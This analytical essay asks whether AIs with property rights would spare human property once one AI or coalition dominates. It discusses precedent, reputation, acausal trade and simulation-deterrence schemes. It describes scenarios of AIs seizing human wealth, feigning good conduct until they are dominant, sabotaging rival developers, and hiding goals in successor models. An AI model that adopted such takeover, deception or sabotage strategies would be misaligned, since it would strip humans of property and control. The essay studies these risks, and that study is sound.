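Each run could start with ten agents that earn credits by working and one owner that holds a tenth of all wealth but can neither work nor defend itself. Every twenty rounds, a stronger generation would arrive, and the oldest agents would lose their jobs but keep their savings, which they could spend for the rest of the run. In any round, a group with more than half of the total strength could take someone else's property and divide it. Each agent's assigned goal would be to spend as much as it could over its whole life, and its instructions would not mention precedent. Models from several developers should take part, because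 copies of one model might act as a single party.

The experimenters would first need to find out whether one seizure makes another more likely. They could write the early history themselves. In half the runs, chosen at random, the first generation would already have robbed the idle owner. In the other half, it would have left the owner alone and received the same amount from elsewhere, so that the agents are equally rich in both. Suppose later generations then rob retired agents in 40 per cent of the runs that began with a robbery and 25 per cent of the others. The first robbery would have cut a retired agent's chance of keeping its savings by a fifth, from 75 to 60 per cent. By the earlier calculation, this should deter a risk-neutral agent from robbing an idle owner with a tenth of all wealth, but not an owner with half.

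Next, the first generation would make its own choice under three conditions:

- Stronger agents will arrive and will see a record of earlier seizures.
- Stronger agents will arrive but will not see the record.
- No stronger agents will ever arrive.

If an agent leaves the idle owner alone because of its training, it should do so about equally often in all three cases. An agent that does so to avoid setting a precedent should rob the owner more often in the second and third cases, because no successor would learn from its example.

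The experimenters could also tell some agents that the idle owner is a human, and others that it is an AI that lost its job when better models came out. If robbing the retired AI made later robberies of retired agents more common, but robbing the human did not, the agents would be distinguishing between humans and AIs, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If both robberies had the same effect, the agents would be treating the human like any other obsolete owner, as Assadi hopes.

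## What is left of these reasons once one system or coalition dominates?

An experiment on the fear of precedent has to include stronger future successors and other agents whose reactions matter, but a dominant AI might face neither. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI can do everything it needs by itself, but the reasons for restraint could also lapse while many AIs were still running.

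### An AI that needs nobody

Suppose one AI owns 98 per cent of all wealth and humans own the other 2. If the AI had equals, or expected stronger successors, the humans' share would be fairly easy to protect, because taking it would be a mistake if that added about 2 percentage points to the AI's own risk of being robbed. But nobody can rob a dominant AI, so taking the humans' share adds nothing to that risk, unless the AI fears aliens or somebody running its world as a simulation. If it also makes everything it uses, it has no trade to lose, and even 2 per cent is worth taking.

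A dominant system or coalition might still leave people alone because they were too unimportant to bother with. Matthew Barnett suggested something like this in the comments on his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which argues, as Assadi does, that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to rebel. He wrote that as humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but less useful, just as people today rarely find hunter-gatherers in their way. That may be a reason not to attack people, but it is a weaker reason not to take their land. Hunter-gatherers are seldom in anyone's way now partly because farmers and settlers took most of the land they once used.

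Barnett also cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties go to war only when bargaining fails, since a deal would spare both sides the losses of fighting. Steven Byrnes, Barnett's main critic in the comments, answered that a deal with much stronger AIs could amount to extortion. Humans would get less from a deal the less the AIs stood to lose in a war. In the end, Byrnes wrote, the AIs might "offer" people only a painless death in return for not resisting.

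An AI that no one could defeat can still need others. In Filan's example, the best AIs rely on weaker ones for 40 per cent of the work, so they have to worry about the weaker AIs' wage demands. That worry disappears once the best AIs can replace the weaker ones with copies of themselves.

### Many AIs that act as one

Yudkowsky and Soares count copies that work towards the same end as one AI, so the number of AIs depends on their goals. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, each with its own bank account. If every copy just wants the world to contain more paperclips, none cares which copy owns the money or fears that another will rob it, so the accounts have, in effect, one owner. If each copy instead wants paperclips of its own, there are a million owners, and Assadi's reasoning applies to them just as well as to AIs from different companies.

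Copies of an AI share a reputation. If one robs a human, observers learn what the others would probably do, because they all had the same training. In a group of a million copies, a theft that gains one copy $1 million could reduce the others' trade. So a large group of copies may have more reason than a lone AI to behave well, as long as the group needs outside customers.

AIs with different goals could also become one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might fuse their minds to avoid wasting resources on competition, or jointly build a successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and has 60 units of wealth, while another wants staples and has 40. Each spends a tenth of its wealth on guarding the rest from the other, which leaves them 54 and 36 to use. A successor that spent 60 on paperclips and 40 on staples wouldn't need those guards, so both AIs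 would get more of what they wanted. The successor would then be the only owner left besides humans, so it could rob humans without alarming a partner.

Assadi told Filan that people seemed to talk about merging minds because it sounded cool, not because it had an obvious use. One use would be to reduce the need for guards. But the only method he mentioned was averaging the weights of two networks of the same size, and it isn't clear that the resulting network would divide its efforts fairly between their goals. Building a successor to an agreed design seems more promising.

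Assadi's objections to joint projects of this kind are stronger. He discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in the design, and a less capable party might be unable to find it. The same could happen with a joint successor. In the example, a risk-neutral AI would gain from the project only if it thought the chance of losing everything to sabotage was below 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, the paperclip AI's expected value would be 0.9 × 60 = 54, the same as it already has. Even honest builders would have to make a successor that reliably pursued the goals they had specified, and human developers can't yet be sure of doing that with their own AIs.

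The two AIs would also have to agree on shares, and private information could prevent that, as Assadi warns. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 of them. The paperclip AI has a secret weapon and expects to win four wars out of five, so it wants at least 64 units. The staple AI doesn't know about the weapon, so it thinks the odds are even and wants at least 40. Those demands total 104, so no division satisfies both. The paperclip AI could prove its strength by revealing the weapon, but the staple AI might then build a defence against it.

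These are good reasons to doubt that AIs with different goals would become a single agent, but dividing up human property would take a much narrower agreement. Byrnes argues that AIs that didn't care about humans could all gain by agreeing to take everything humans own, and that very competent, selfish AIs would presumably manage to agree. Assadi can answer that each AI would fear what might follow. A working treaty bot would remove much of that fear, because its builders could have it protect every AI's property and no human's. An AI that trusted the bot to protect its savings would have little reason to care about precedent.

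### Reading minds instead of records

AIs that could inspect each other's minds would have less need to study how others had treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even if inspection proves hard, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. They admit this would be a lot of trouble, but think it could be worth it for a guarantee that nobody would break a deal.

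Assadi doubts that AIs could inspect each other reliably, but he accepts that they might learn something by showing each other their weights, the numbers that make up a network. He isn't sure this would give them an advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. But he agreed with Filan that people already understand the insides of AIs better than neuroscientists understand brains.

A rough calculation shows how good inspection would have to be before the treatment of humans stopped mattering. Suppose an observer thinks that 20 per cent of AIs would cheat other AIs, and that 80 per cent of these cheats and 40 per cent of the honest AIs would rob humans when they could. Out of 100 AIs, 16 cheats and 32 honest AIs would then rob humans, so a third of the robbers would be cheats. Only 4 of the 52 AIs that spared humans would be cheats. The observer then inspects an AI's mind and finds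 nothing wrong.

| Quality of inspection | Chance that an AI that robbed humans is a cheat | Chance that an AI that spared humans is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 33% | 8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 11% | 2% |
| Right 99% of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If inspection is nearly perfect, both AIs are safe to trade with, and an AI loses almost no trade by robbing humans. If inspection is less reliable, the observer still has reason to ask the robber for a deposit. So the reputation argument weakens gradually as inspection improves.

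AIs' ability to read one another may also improve unevenly. A strong AI could perhaps read a weak one long before the weak one could read it. Assadi is counting on the weaker AIs to be alarmed, but they would still have to judge the strong ones by their conduct.

### When nobody expects to be next

Fear of successors would fade if AI reached the limits Filan imagined, where no better AI was possible. But a leading AI wouldn't have to wait for that if it could stop others from building rivals. It might buy most of the world's chips, persuade governments to ban training larger models, or sabotage companies that tried to train them.

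Suppose that if an AI robbed humans, any stronger successor would be 30 percentage points more likely to rob it. An AI certain to be overtaken would leave a human holding of 2 per cent alone, because the added risk of 30 points exceeds the 2 points needed to deter it. If the AI is 95 per cent sure that it can block every successor, the added risk falls to 1.5 points (5 per cent of 30), so it gains by robbing the humans.

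A leader that blocks rivals might also stop improving itself, because it would have to trust any better version it trained not to take its property. It would still need a good reputation if it depended on other AIs for work or supplies. Its future trading partners would know that it had crushed competitors, and might worry about what it would do to them.

### Behaving well until the last round

An AI that expects to dominate later may have good reason to behave well until then. Suppose it trades with a weaker AI once a year for three years and will be dominant after that. The payoffs are those in Salib and Goldstein's contract example when there is no court to enforce the contract. Each AI gets 3 if both trade honestly and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

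If both AIs know when the trade will end, they can work backwards from the last year. In year three, neither has any later trade to protect. Each does better by cheating, whether the other is honest (5 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0). In year two, both know they will cheat in year three however they behave now, so being honest gains them nothing and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to year one. Each ends up with 3 over the three years, when honest trade would have brought each of them 9. Economists call this the last-period problem.

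Now suppose that only the stronger AI knows about the deadline, and that its partner will trade honestly until somebody cheats it. The stronger AI does best by trading honestly for two years and cheating in the third, for a total of 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. Cheating in year two would leave it with 9, because its partner would cheat back in year three, and cheating in year one would leave it with 7. It therefore stays honest while it still has future trade to lose. For the same reason, an AI that would lose its trading partners by robbing humans might put off the robbery until it no longer needed those partners.

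Trade can survive if neither side knows when it will end. Suppose that after each year there is an even chance of another year of trade. Honest trade is then worth 6 on average. Cheating is also worth 6, with 5 now and an average of 1 from the years of mutual cheating that follow. If the chance of another year is any higher, honest trade is worth more. But a rising AI will probably know more than its partners about how soon it will stop needing them. Byrnes thinks that very capable AIs with no goodwill towards one another would prepare such betrayals in advance and watch constantly for a chance to carry them out.

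In a similar exchange in an older online discussion, one participant argued that an AI would respect property for a very long time, because people would want to turn it off if it didn't. Another replied that it might do so for much of its development and then strike once it had a good chance of overpowering everyone. Both could be right if the AI took a long time to become that strong. Either way, people could infer little from the AI's long record of respecting property about what it would do once nobody could stop it.

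Weaker AIs that saw the danger would want to stop any AI from becoming dominant, just as the warlord Ben wanted to stop Cleo from becoming dominant when he refused to help her expel Ada. This would benefit humans too, even though the AIs would be acting for their own sake. But the AIs would have to act early, and each would be tempted to leave the work to the others.

### What Assadi's replies cover

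| What has changed | Which argument lapses | Assadi's reply | Case the reply doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI is stronger than all the others together | Both | It may still need weaker AIs' work | An AI that can do everything itself |
| Several AIs act as one | Both, unless they still need outsiders | Private information, commitment problems, opaque networks and sabotage keep them apart | Copies that already share a goal |
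| AIs can read each other's minds | Reputation | Neural networks are opaque even to themselves | AIs that redesign themselves to be readable |
| No stronger AI is coming | Precedent | The leader may still need weaker AIs' work | A leader whose copies can do all the work |

Assadi told Filan that any solution to the danger of an AI that could do everything itself would have to come from elsewhere. He mentioned the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's idea that companies should pay punitive damages if they come close to causing an intelligence explosion. He also thought people might be able to do little about the danger. His main defence is that such an AI is unlikely.

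### The chance of a sudden leap

Assadi's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster. One AI might then get far ahead of the rest of the world before anybody could build more chips. (His estimate of the risk of catastrophe has the same range but is separate.)

The estimate depends on Davidson and Eth's r, the number of software doublings for each doubling of research effort. In a simple version of their model, AIs do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 2, the next doubling takes eight and a half months and the one after that takes six. If r is 0.5, those two doublings take two years and four years.

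Assadi calls the estimates of r extremely noisy. He most trusts the estimate for computer chess, which is also the lowest, because it uses a continuous record of changes to the program Stockfish. Other estimates rely on rough measures of research effort, such as the number of computer science degrees that British universities awarded.

He goes from even odds that r has recently been above 1 to only 5 or 10 per cent because AIs in an explosion would have no new chips or outside data. He says that you can discover new facts about chess by sitting in a room, but not about geography. This is a good reason to expect r to fall during an explosion, but it doesn't establish how far, so the size of his adjustment is largely a matter of judgement.

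An explosion would be particularly dangerous because it would turn a short lead into a huge one. Suppose r is 2 and a rival follows the leader along the same path, two months behind. At first the leader's software is about 10 per cent more efficient than the rival's. After a little over three years it is four times as efficient, and less than two months later, more than a hundred times. In the simple model, growth then becomes infinite, so some physical limit would have to stop it. If r were exactly 1, efficiency would double every year and the leader's advantage would stay at about 12 per cent.

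Assadi also expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their skills are uneven. AIs that do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as people do, but the pattern is different. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, AIs could solve olympiad mathematics problems but still had trouble booking a flight. If their abilities keep growing unevenly, they won't go suddenly from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to need it. This is a reason to expect years of cooperation, but one AI could still dominate later, after the last gaps in its abilities have closed.

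Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that some breakthrough will let a single AI overtake its competitors and control the world, but they describe the question as a "hard call" and give no figure. They add that a plan that depends on AIs struggling to coordinate is off to a bad start. Assadi would presumably answer that a 5 or 10 per cent risk doesn't make a plan useless in the remaining cases.

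But his 5 to 10 per cent isn't the chance that one AI or coalition will dominate, because an explosion might happen in several companies at once, and an AI or a coalition might come to dominate slowly. Filan asked about a single AI that gradually got far ahead without any rivals, and about twenty AIs that all took off fast. Assadi thought both were worse than gradual progress among many AIs, but not as bad as one AI that improved very quickly. He didn't know which of the two was worse.

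The slow routes to dominance could easily matter more than the fast one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an explosion is 7.5 per cent and that half of explosions would leave one AI in charge. The fast route then adds a little under 4 percentage points to the chance of dominance. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of slow dominance when no explosion happens, the slow routes add about 9 more.

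### The dispute under Barnett's post

Barnett expects AIs that can plan and act for themselves to appear well before any AI could take over the world. At that stage, he argues, even an AI that cared only about paperclips would do better by working and trading than by stealing, because people could catch it and switch it off. For the later period, when people could no longer do this, he relies partly on the precedent argument. He compares the norms he expects among AIs to those that protect the elderly, which people keep partly because they expect to grow old.

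Byrnes thinks such norms would be fragile among selfish AIs. In his view, human societies work because almost everyone wants to fit in and follow the rules. If about 1 per cent of people don't care about rules, the rest can shame and punish them, but if 99 per cent of AIs didn't care, nobody could count on police, judges or soldiers to enforce anything. A broad coalition might also move to new rules that suited it better.

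One commenter compared future AIs with companies and states, which can also be ruthless but are more or less kept in check by institutions. Byrnes answered that a company can grow only by adding staff, who have goals of their own. An AI can run many copies that share its goals and communicate quickly, so it could grow very large without the usual internal quarrels. He therefore expected a small number of AIs, perhaps "as small as 1", to have massive power.

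Another commenter, who works on techniques for controlling AIs that might be untrustworthy, thought the two men disagreed mainly about how AI would develop. Barnett expected capabilities to grow more gradually and spread more widely than his critics did. This seems right. Even selfish AIs have reason to care about precedent and reputation if hundreds of them stay at roughly the same level for decades, but nobody can enforce Barnett's norms if one AI gets a long way ahead.

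### Who is ahead, and by how much

Measurements of today's models give Barnett some support. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of AI capability. Its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

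The count is of models, so it rises even when a company replaces its own leading model. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. If a government took control of its country's AI companies, seventeen changes of leader among them would offer little protection against dominance by that government or its AIs.

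Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, make it harder for one company to keep a monopoly. Since January 2026 the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap is larger for some skills, including cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, although some private tests may exaggerate it by running open models through third-party services that worsen their performance.

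People outside the leading companies can probably get a model as good as today's best within a year. If progress stays steady, it would be hard for anyone to dominate through better software alone, though a company could still get ahead by owning most of the chips. But in an explosion, a four-month lag would be more than enough for the leader to dominate. The rival in the earlier example was only two months behind and still lost almost all its influence.

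Epoch's index also can't include models that companies haven't let outsiders test. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than anyone outside it knew, and this matters more as AIs do more of the research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

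*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of AI labour for each workday of their own. Research was not necessarily going four times as fast, because some of the AI work may have been useless or needed correction, and extra labour helps less if experiments have to wait for chips. The figure is better evidence of how soon AIs might do most of the research than of whether r would be above 1 when they did.

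Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers, called for mandatory safety rules and hoped that AI companies would slow down voluntarily. If they all slowed down, the others would have time to catch up with any leader before its lead became decisive. Dominance would become more likely if every company except the leader slowed down.

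### Many companies, few AIs

Even if many companies stay in business, their AI workers may form only a few independent parties. Suppose that, of a thousand companies, six hundred hire copies of one model, three hundred hire copies of another and a hundred hire copies of a third. If all copies of a model share the same goals, there are only three parties. If power is proportional to numbers, the first party has more than half of it and could expel the others under the majority rule in the warlord model. The number of employers would matter only if they could keep control of the AIs they had hired.

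Models from different companies may also have more in common than their makers intended. They learn from much of the same internet text, and the preference for model-written prose that researchers found earlier seems to extend to text from other companies' models. AIs with similar preferences are still separate agents and can act against each other, just as two people who both love money can rob each other. But similar preferences might make it easier for AIs to agree on a rule that protects them and excludes humans.

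But AIs from the same company don't always act together. About 500 of the OpenAI agents that made contact in July 2026 stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face. Two copies of one model that kept their own memories and savings for years might diverge much further, until they had as much reason to fear each other as any other two owners.

Whether the AIs' goals diverge may depend on who builds their successors. If AIs do more of the research, a few models could shape many of the next ones. Suppose three rival companies use the same coding model to write their training software and check the results. If that model had its own goals and could hide its work, it might pass those goals on to all three companies' next models. The companies would still compete for customers, but their AIs might count as a single AI by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

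## Could a dominant AI still have someone stronger to fear?

An AI that had beaten or absorbed every rival could be sure that nobody on Earth could rob it, but not that nobody elsewhere could. Older and stronger AIs might exist around other stars, or the AI might be running inside a simulation whose operators could switch it off. If it thought these AIs or operators might judge it by how it had treated humans, it would have a selfish reason to leave humans alone, even without a successor to fear or customers to lose.

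The British statistician I. J. Good, one of the first people to write about superintelligent machines, suggested treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. A selfish AI would follow this rule only if doing so made its superiors kinder. Scott Alexander's short story "The Demiurge's Older Brother" describes how that might happen. A new superintelligence realises that older ones may exist far away, and works out a bargain with one it has never met.

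### A tiny risk against a tiny gain

A dominant AI may be very unlikely to meet someone stronger who would punish it for robbing humans, but it may also have very little to gain from robbing them. Suppose an AI controls every star in a galaxy of 100 billion except one, which belongs to humans. It thinks there is a one in a million chance that someone stronger will judge it one day, taking everything it has if it robbed humans and nothing if it spared them. If it takes the humans' star, it gains one star but loses, on average, about 100,000. It should leave the star alone unless the chance of being judged is below about one in 100 billion.

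The same risk would not protect humans who owned 2 per cent of the galaxy, because the AI would gain 2 billion stars by taking their property, about 20,000 times as many as it could expect to lose.

A newly dominant AI would control little beyond Earth, where humans might still own a large share of everything. The argument would give it a reason for restraint only if it was already thinking about the galaxy it expected to control later and cared about the distant future. If it valued a dollar next year at 95 cents today, as in the earlier examples, it would value a dollar in a thousand years at far less than a trillionth of a cent, and would hardly worry about aliens it might meet then.

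### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives reasons to think that someone stronger exists. His paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, such as galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host is likely because there are several ways one could exist. The universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. There may be many universes. Or we may live in a simulation, which would need at least one simulator.

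The host may care what happens in places it can't reach, and may be able to influence them anyway. Suppose an AI here wants paperclips to exist anywhere. A civilisation in another galaxy could decide to make some if it predicted that AIs like this one would follow its norms. If the AI works this out, it has a reason to follow those norms. The AI might also come within the host's physical reach later, for example by meeting aliens as it expands. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would have selfish as well as moral reasons to respect cosmic norms, and would be better than people at discovering them.

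He doesn't claim that these norms would protect human property. He lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, such as giving each civilisation one vote or giving more votes to older or more powerful ones. If the weighting depended on power, humans' claims might count for almost nothing.

The host might even side with an AI that robbed its makers. Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs that did not turn out as their makers intended. If such AIs usually ended up with the same goal, they might prefer humans to fail at alignment too, since that would produce another AI with that goal. They would be unlikely to punish the new AI for robbing its makers if most of them had done the same.

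Bostrom also notes that some selfish reasons for following norms depend on uncertainty, and a better-informed civilisation might no longer be uncertain. A young AI might spare humans because it didn't know whether it was the strongest, then take everything they owned a million years later, once it was sure.

### Cooperating without contact

This kind of influence relies on acausal cooperation, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. In the simplest case, two copies of one computer program run in separate rooms and play the contract game without a court. Each earns 3 if both trade honestly and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

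Each program knows that the other has the same code and information, so they will make the same choice. Both will be honest and get 3, or both will cheat and get 1. Neither can get 5, because that would require the copies to choose differently. A program that reasons this way will be honest, although it cannot affect the other room.

The parties needn't be exact copies. If the other party makes the same choice as you with probability c, you average 3c by being honest and c + 5(1 − c) by cheating. Honesty is better if c is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

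Some decision theorists reject this reasoning. They say that since you can't affect the other party's choice, you should take the action that leaves you better off whatever that choice is, which here means cheating. An AI that agreed with them would ignore distant strangers unless they could reach it.

Filan explained the idea to Assadi using the example of two people in different galaxies. Each could do something at home that the other would value. Each works out that the other probably exists, and does the favour on the understanding that the other will do the same only if he does. Both end up better off without ever exchanging a message.

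For human property to be protected this way, an AI here would have to spare humans, and a stronger AI elsewhere, reasoning in the same way, would have to spare that AI. Humans would benefit from this bargain without contributing anything to it.

The chain works only if the two AIs are making the same kind of decision. If each is deciding whether to rob somebody much weaker, their answers will probably match. But the AI here might be deciding whether to rob humans, while the stronger one is deciding whether to rob another AI, and one could answer yes and the other no without inconsistency. A rule that only AIs may own property would therefore be the same problem for the argument between galaxies as it is on Earth.

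### Judges who want opposite things

Assadi's main objection to acausal cooperation applies here too, although he and Filan were discussing it as a possible next leap in coordination, not as a way to protect property from a dominant AI. He accepts that you can cooperate at a distance with somebody you know well enough to simulate, but not with a stranger you know nothing about. If you could, he could invent a being with any preferences he liked and then find that he had to trade with it. He could imagine an alien that would punish an AI for robbing humans, but he could also imagine one that would punish it for sparing them.

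Assadi mentioned Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that tortures people who didn't help to create it, as a warning. Hardly anyone believes in it, and he thinks it shows what is wrong with bargaining with unknown beings.

Filan replied that some beings are more likely to exist than others. He thought that many civilisations had probably arisen through something like biological evolution, and that some would be enough like ours for us to guess how they think. He cited Caspar Oesterheld, whom he had interviewed about this kind of cooperation. Filan thought evolution was more likely to produce a wish to cooperate than a wish to wreck others' cooperation, because the wish to wreck it would not benefit the beings that had it. Assadi answered that the aliens might want the opposite of whatever you were doing. He also thought that knowing a being had evolved told us very little about what it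 would want.

In the galaxy example, the two judges' demands cancel only if both kinds of judge are almost equally likely. If the chance of a judge who punishes robbery is one in a million, the chance of one who punishes restraint must match it to within about one part in 100,000. Otherwise, the difference matters more to the AI than the humans' star. Such a close match is unlikely, but either kind of judge could be the more likely one. If the AI thought judges who punish restraint were slightly more likely, it would rob humans even if it had no use for their star.

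So Filan has to show which kind of judge is more common. His point about evolution gives some reason to expect more traders than wreckers. But an alien keen to trade with AIs might not care how those AIs treated creatures with nothing to sell.

### A test that the AI can't recognise

The AI could more easily guess what its judges wanted if they were human. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes a way to arrange this that Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007. Nelson promised that if people succeeded in building a friendly superintelligence, it would copy the hostile AI that might have arisen instead. The friendly AI would put the copy in a simulated world and turn it off if it destroyed the humans there. A real hostile AI that knew of this promise couldn't tell whether it was the copy, so it might spare humans.

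Turchin addresses his paper to future AIs, which he expects to read whatever people have written about AI. He asks them to spend a millionth of their resources on being kind to humans, which he thinks would improve their chances of survival by more than a millionth.

He expects some AIs to reply that they ignore very small probabilities. He answers that the chance of being in a simulation isn't small, and is probably above one half. But that is the chance of being in any simulation, which could be one built to study the weather, and the AI needs to know the chance of being in one that tests how it treats people.

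Turchin also answers the objection that opposite risks cancel out. Killing humans is irreversible, while an AI that spares them can still kill them later if it finds a good reason. This is a fair reason to be careful with lives, but it gives less protection to property, because an AI that has taken a mine can give it back or build the owner a better one. A cautious AI might therefore take everything humans owned and keep records so that it could make amends if someone stronger objected.

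*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the proposal, which relies mainly on a reward. In its scenario, humans build a friendly superintelligence, settle a large part of the universe, and then run many simulations of worlds that are about to build powerful AI. If an AI takes over one of these worlds and changes its own code so that it will never harm the people on Earth, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before making the change, it can expect at best a server to run on.

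An AI that takes over the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of the simulations. If it spares the Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is not. With p as the chance that it is in such a simulation, sparing the Earth is better if

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The AI has to alter its code before it can tell whether its world is real. This timing is meant to stop it from changing its mind later. As it spreads across the universe, it may become certain that its world is real, but by then it will have made itself unable to harm people.

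### Promises by people who will be safe

The scheme has a commitment problem, because people would be promising to give away planets after the danger had passed. Commenters on the post pointed out that nobody today can bind distant descendants. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures, and that this was closer to his proposal.

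Another commenter pointed out that a young AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep their promise to pay either, and would put the odds at about even. At those odds, it would still spare the Earth as long as p was above 1/6.

### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares, who thinks people misunderstand what a sophisticated decision theory would lead an AI to do. Soares argues that such an AI would cooperate only if the other side's choice depended on the AI's, not because it liked cooperation. He gives the example of playing against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock will cooperate whatever you do, so you should cheat it.

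He thinks humans would be in the rock's position if they released an AI in return for a promise of half the universe. They couldn't read its mind well enough to tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, so they would release either, and the treacherous AI would get twice as many paperclips as the honest one. This is a strong objection to bargains that rely on people's judgement of the AI they are about to release. But in Matolcsi's scheme, a friendly superintelligence checks the simulated AI's conduct before paying it, so the payment depends on what the AI does.

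Soares also asks why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans. They might instead reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that an AI would look for simulators with a reason to simulate this moment in Earth's history. The obvious candidates are Earth's descendants, either humans or AIs, and he thinks the humans would have at least as much reason as the AIs to simulate it.

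In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares argues that if humans win in only a few of the possible histories, they have to give up enough in those few to cover the many in which they lose. If they win in one history out of 1,000, saving one planet in each of the other 999 would mean handing over at least 999 planets, which they could easily do if they had settled even one galaxy. But Soares thinks their chance of winning may be far lower than people suppose, because the result may already be nearly certain. If winning would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, humans would win in about one history out of 38 billion trillion. He estimates that they would then struggle to secure a single star for the humans who lost, even by giving up everything they had.

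Matolcsi doesn't think the odds are that bad. He also argues that the AI should consider how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, rather than our chances of success from our present position. If a world like ours had a good chance 200 years ago, its descendants in the histories that went well could compensate the AI on behalf of the histories that went wrong later.

Soares also objected that the winners would have to guess what the AIs in other histories wanted. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. This is a smaller problem for the simulation scheme, because the humans meet each AI and can offer it planets to use more or less as it likes.

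One commenter objected that an AI that had won could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for ignoring humans. If AIs win in 99 histories out of 100, they have 99 times the resources for this that humans do. The commenter expected the two sides to divide things roughly in proportion to their chances of winning, and didn't know whether the humans' share would keep them alive for an hour, a year or a billion years.

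Another commenter thought the simulations were a distraction, since humans and AIs in different histories could trade acausally without them. Matolcsi agreed that ideal reasoners could do this in theory, but he doubted that the first AI to take over would be an ideal reasoner. A less sophisticated AI might never consider trading with another history, but it might well worry about being in a simulation.

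### A planet without the title deeds

Matolcsi's scheme might work because he asks for very little. He wants the AI to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. He would give it the full ten planets only if it killed nobody. He would give it two if it left only some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept their minds running in a virtual world.

Even the full reward might not make the AI gentle while it was taking over. Matolcsi admits that it might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of being first, because a better chance of getting the whole universe would be worth far more to it than ten planets.

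The AI could also lose more than one planet by leaving the Earth habitable, since it might expand faster if it turned the whole surface into factories. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks the AI could lose up to one part in 100 million for each year of delay. He would raise the payment to cover this. But the AI could shorten the delay by taking the mines, ports and power stations it needed and leaving people the rest.

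The terms of his bargain would let the AI cancel people's shares or take their data centres, though people living freely on Earth would presumably keep their homes and perhaps their farms. A judge who checked only that people were alive and free would not object to this.

Soares describes a way to satisfy a distant judge that would take even fewer resources. An AI might kill everyone but keep scans of their brains, in case it met friendly aliens who would pay for them. The aliens might then give those people somewhere to live, but they would have lost everything they owned on Earth.

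If humans had owned 2 per cent of all wealth, being left with Turchin's millionth would cut their share to a 20,000th of what it had been. They might still be far richer than anyone alive today, because he calculates that a millionth of a galaxy's energy is the output of 100,000 stars. But they would be living on an allowance, and the AI would decide who got it. A woman who had owned a shipping company might receive more each year than the company ever earned, and still have nothing she could sell or leave to her children.
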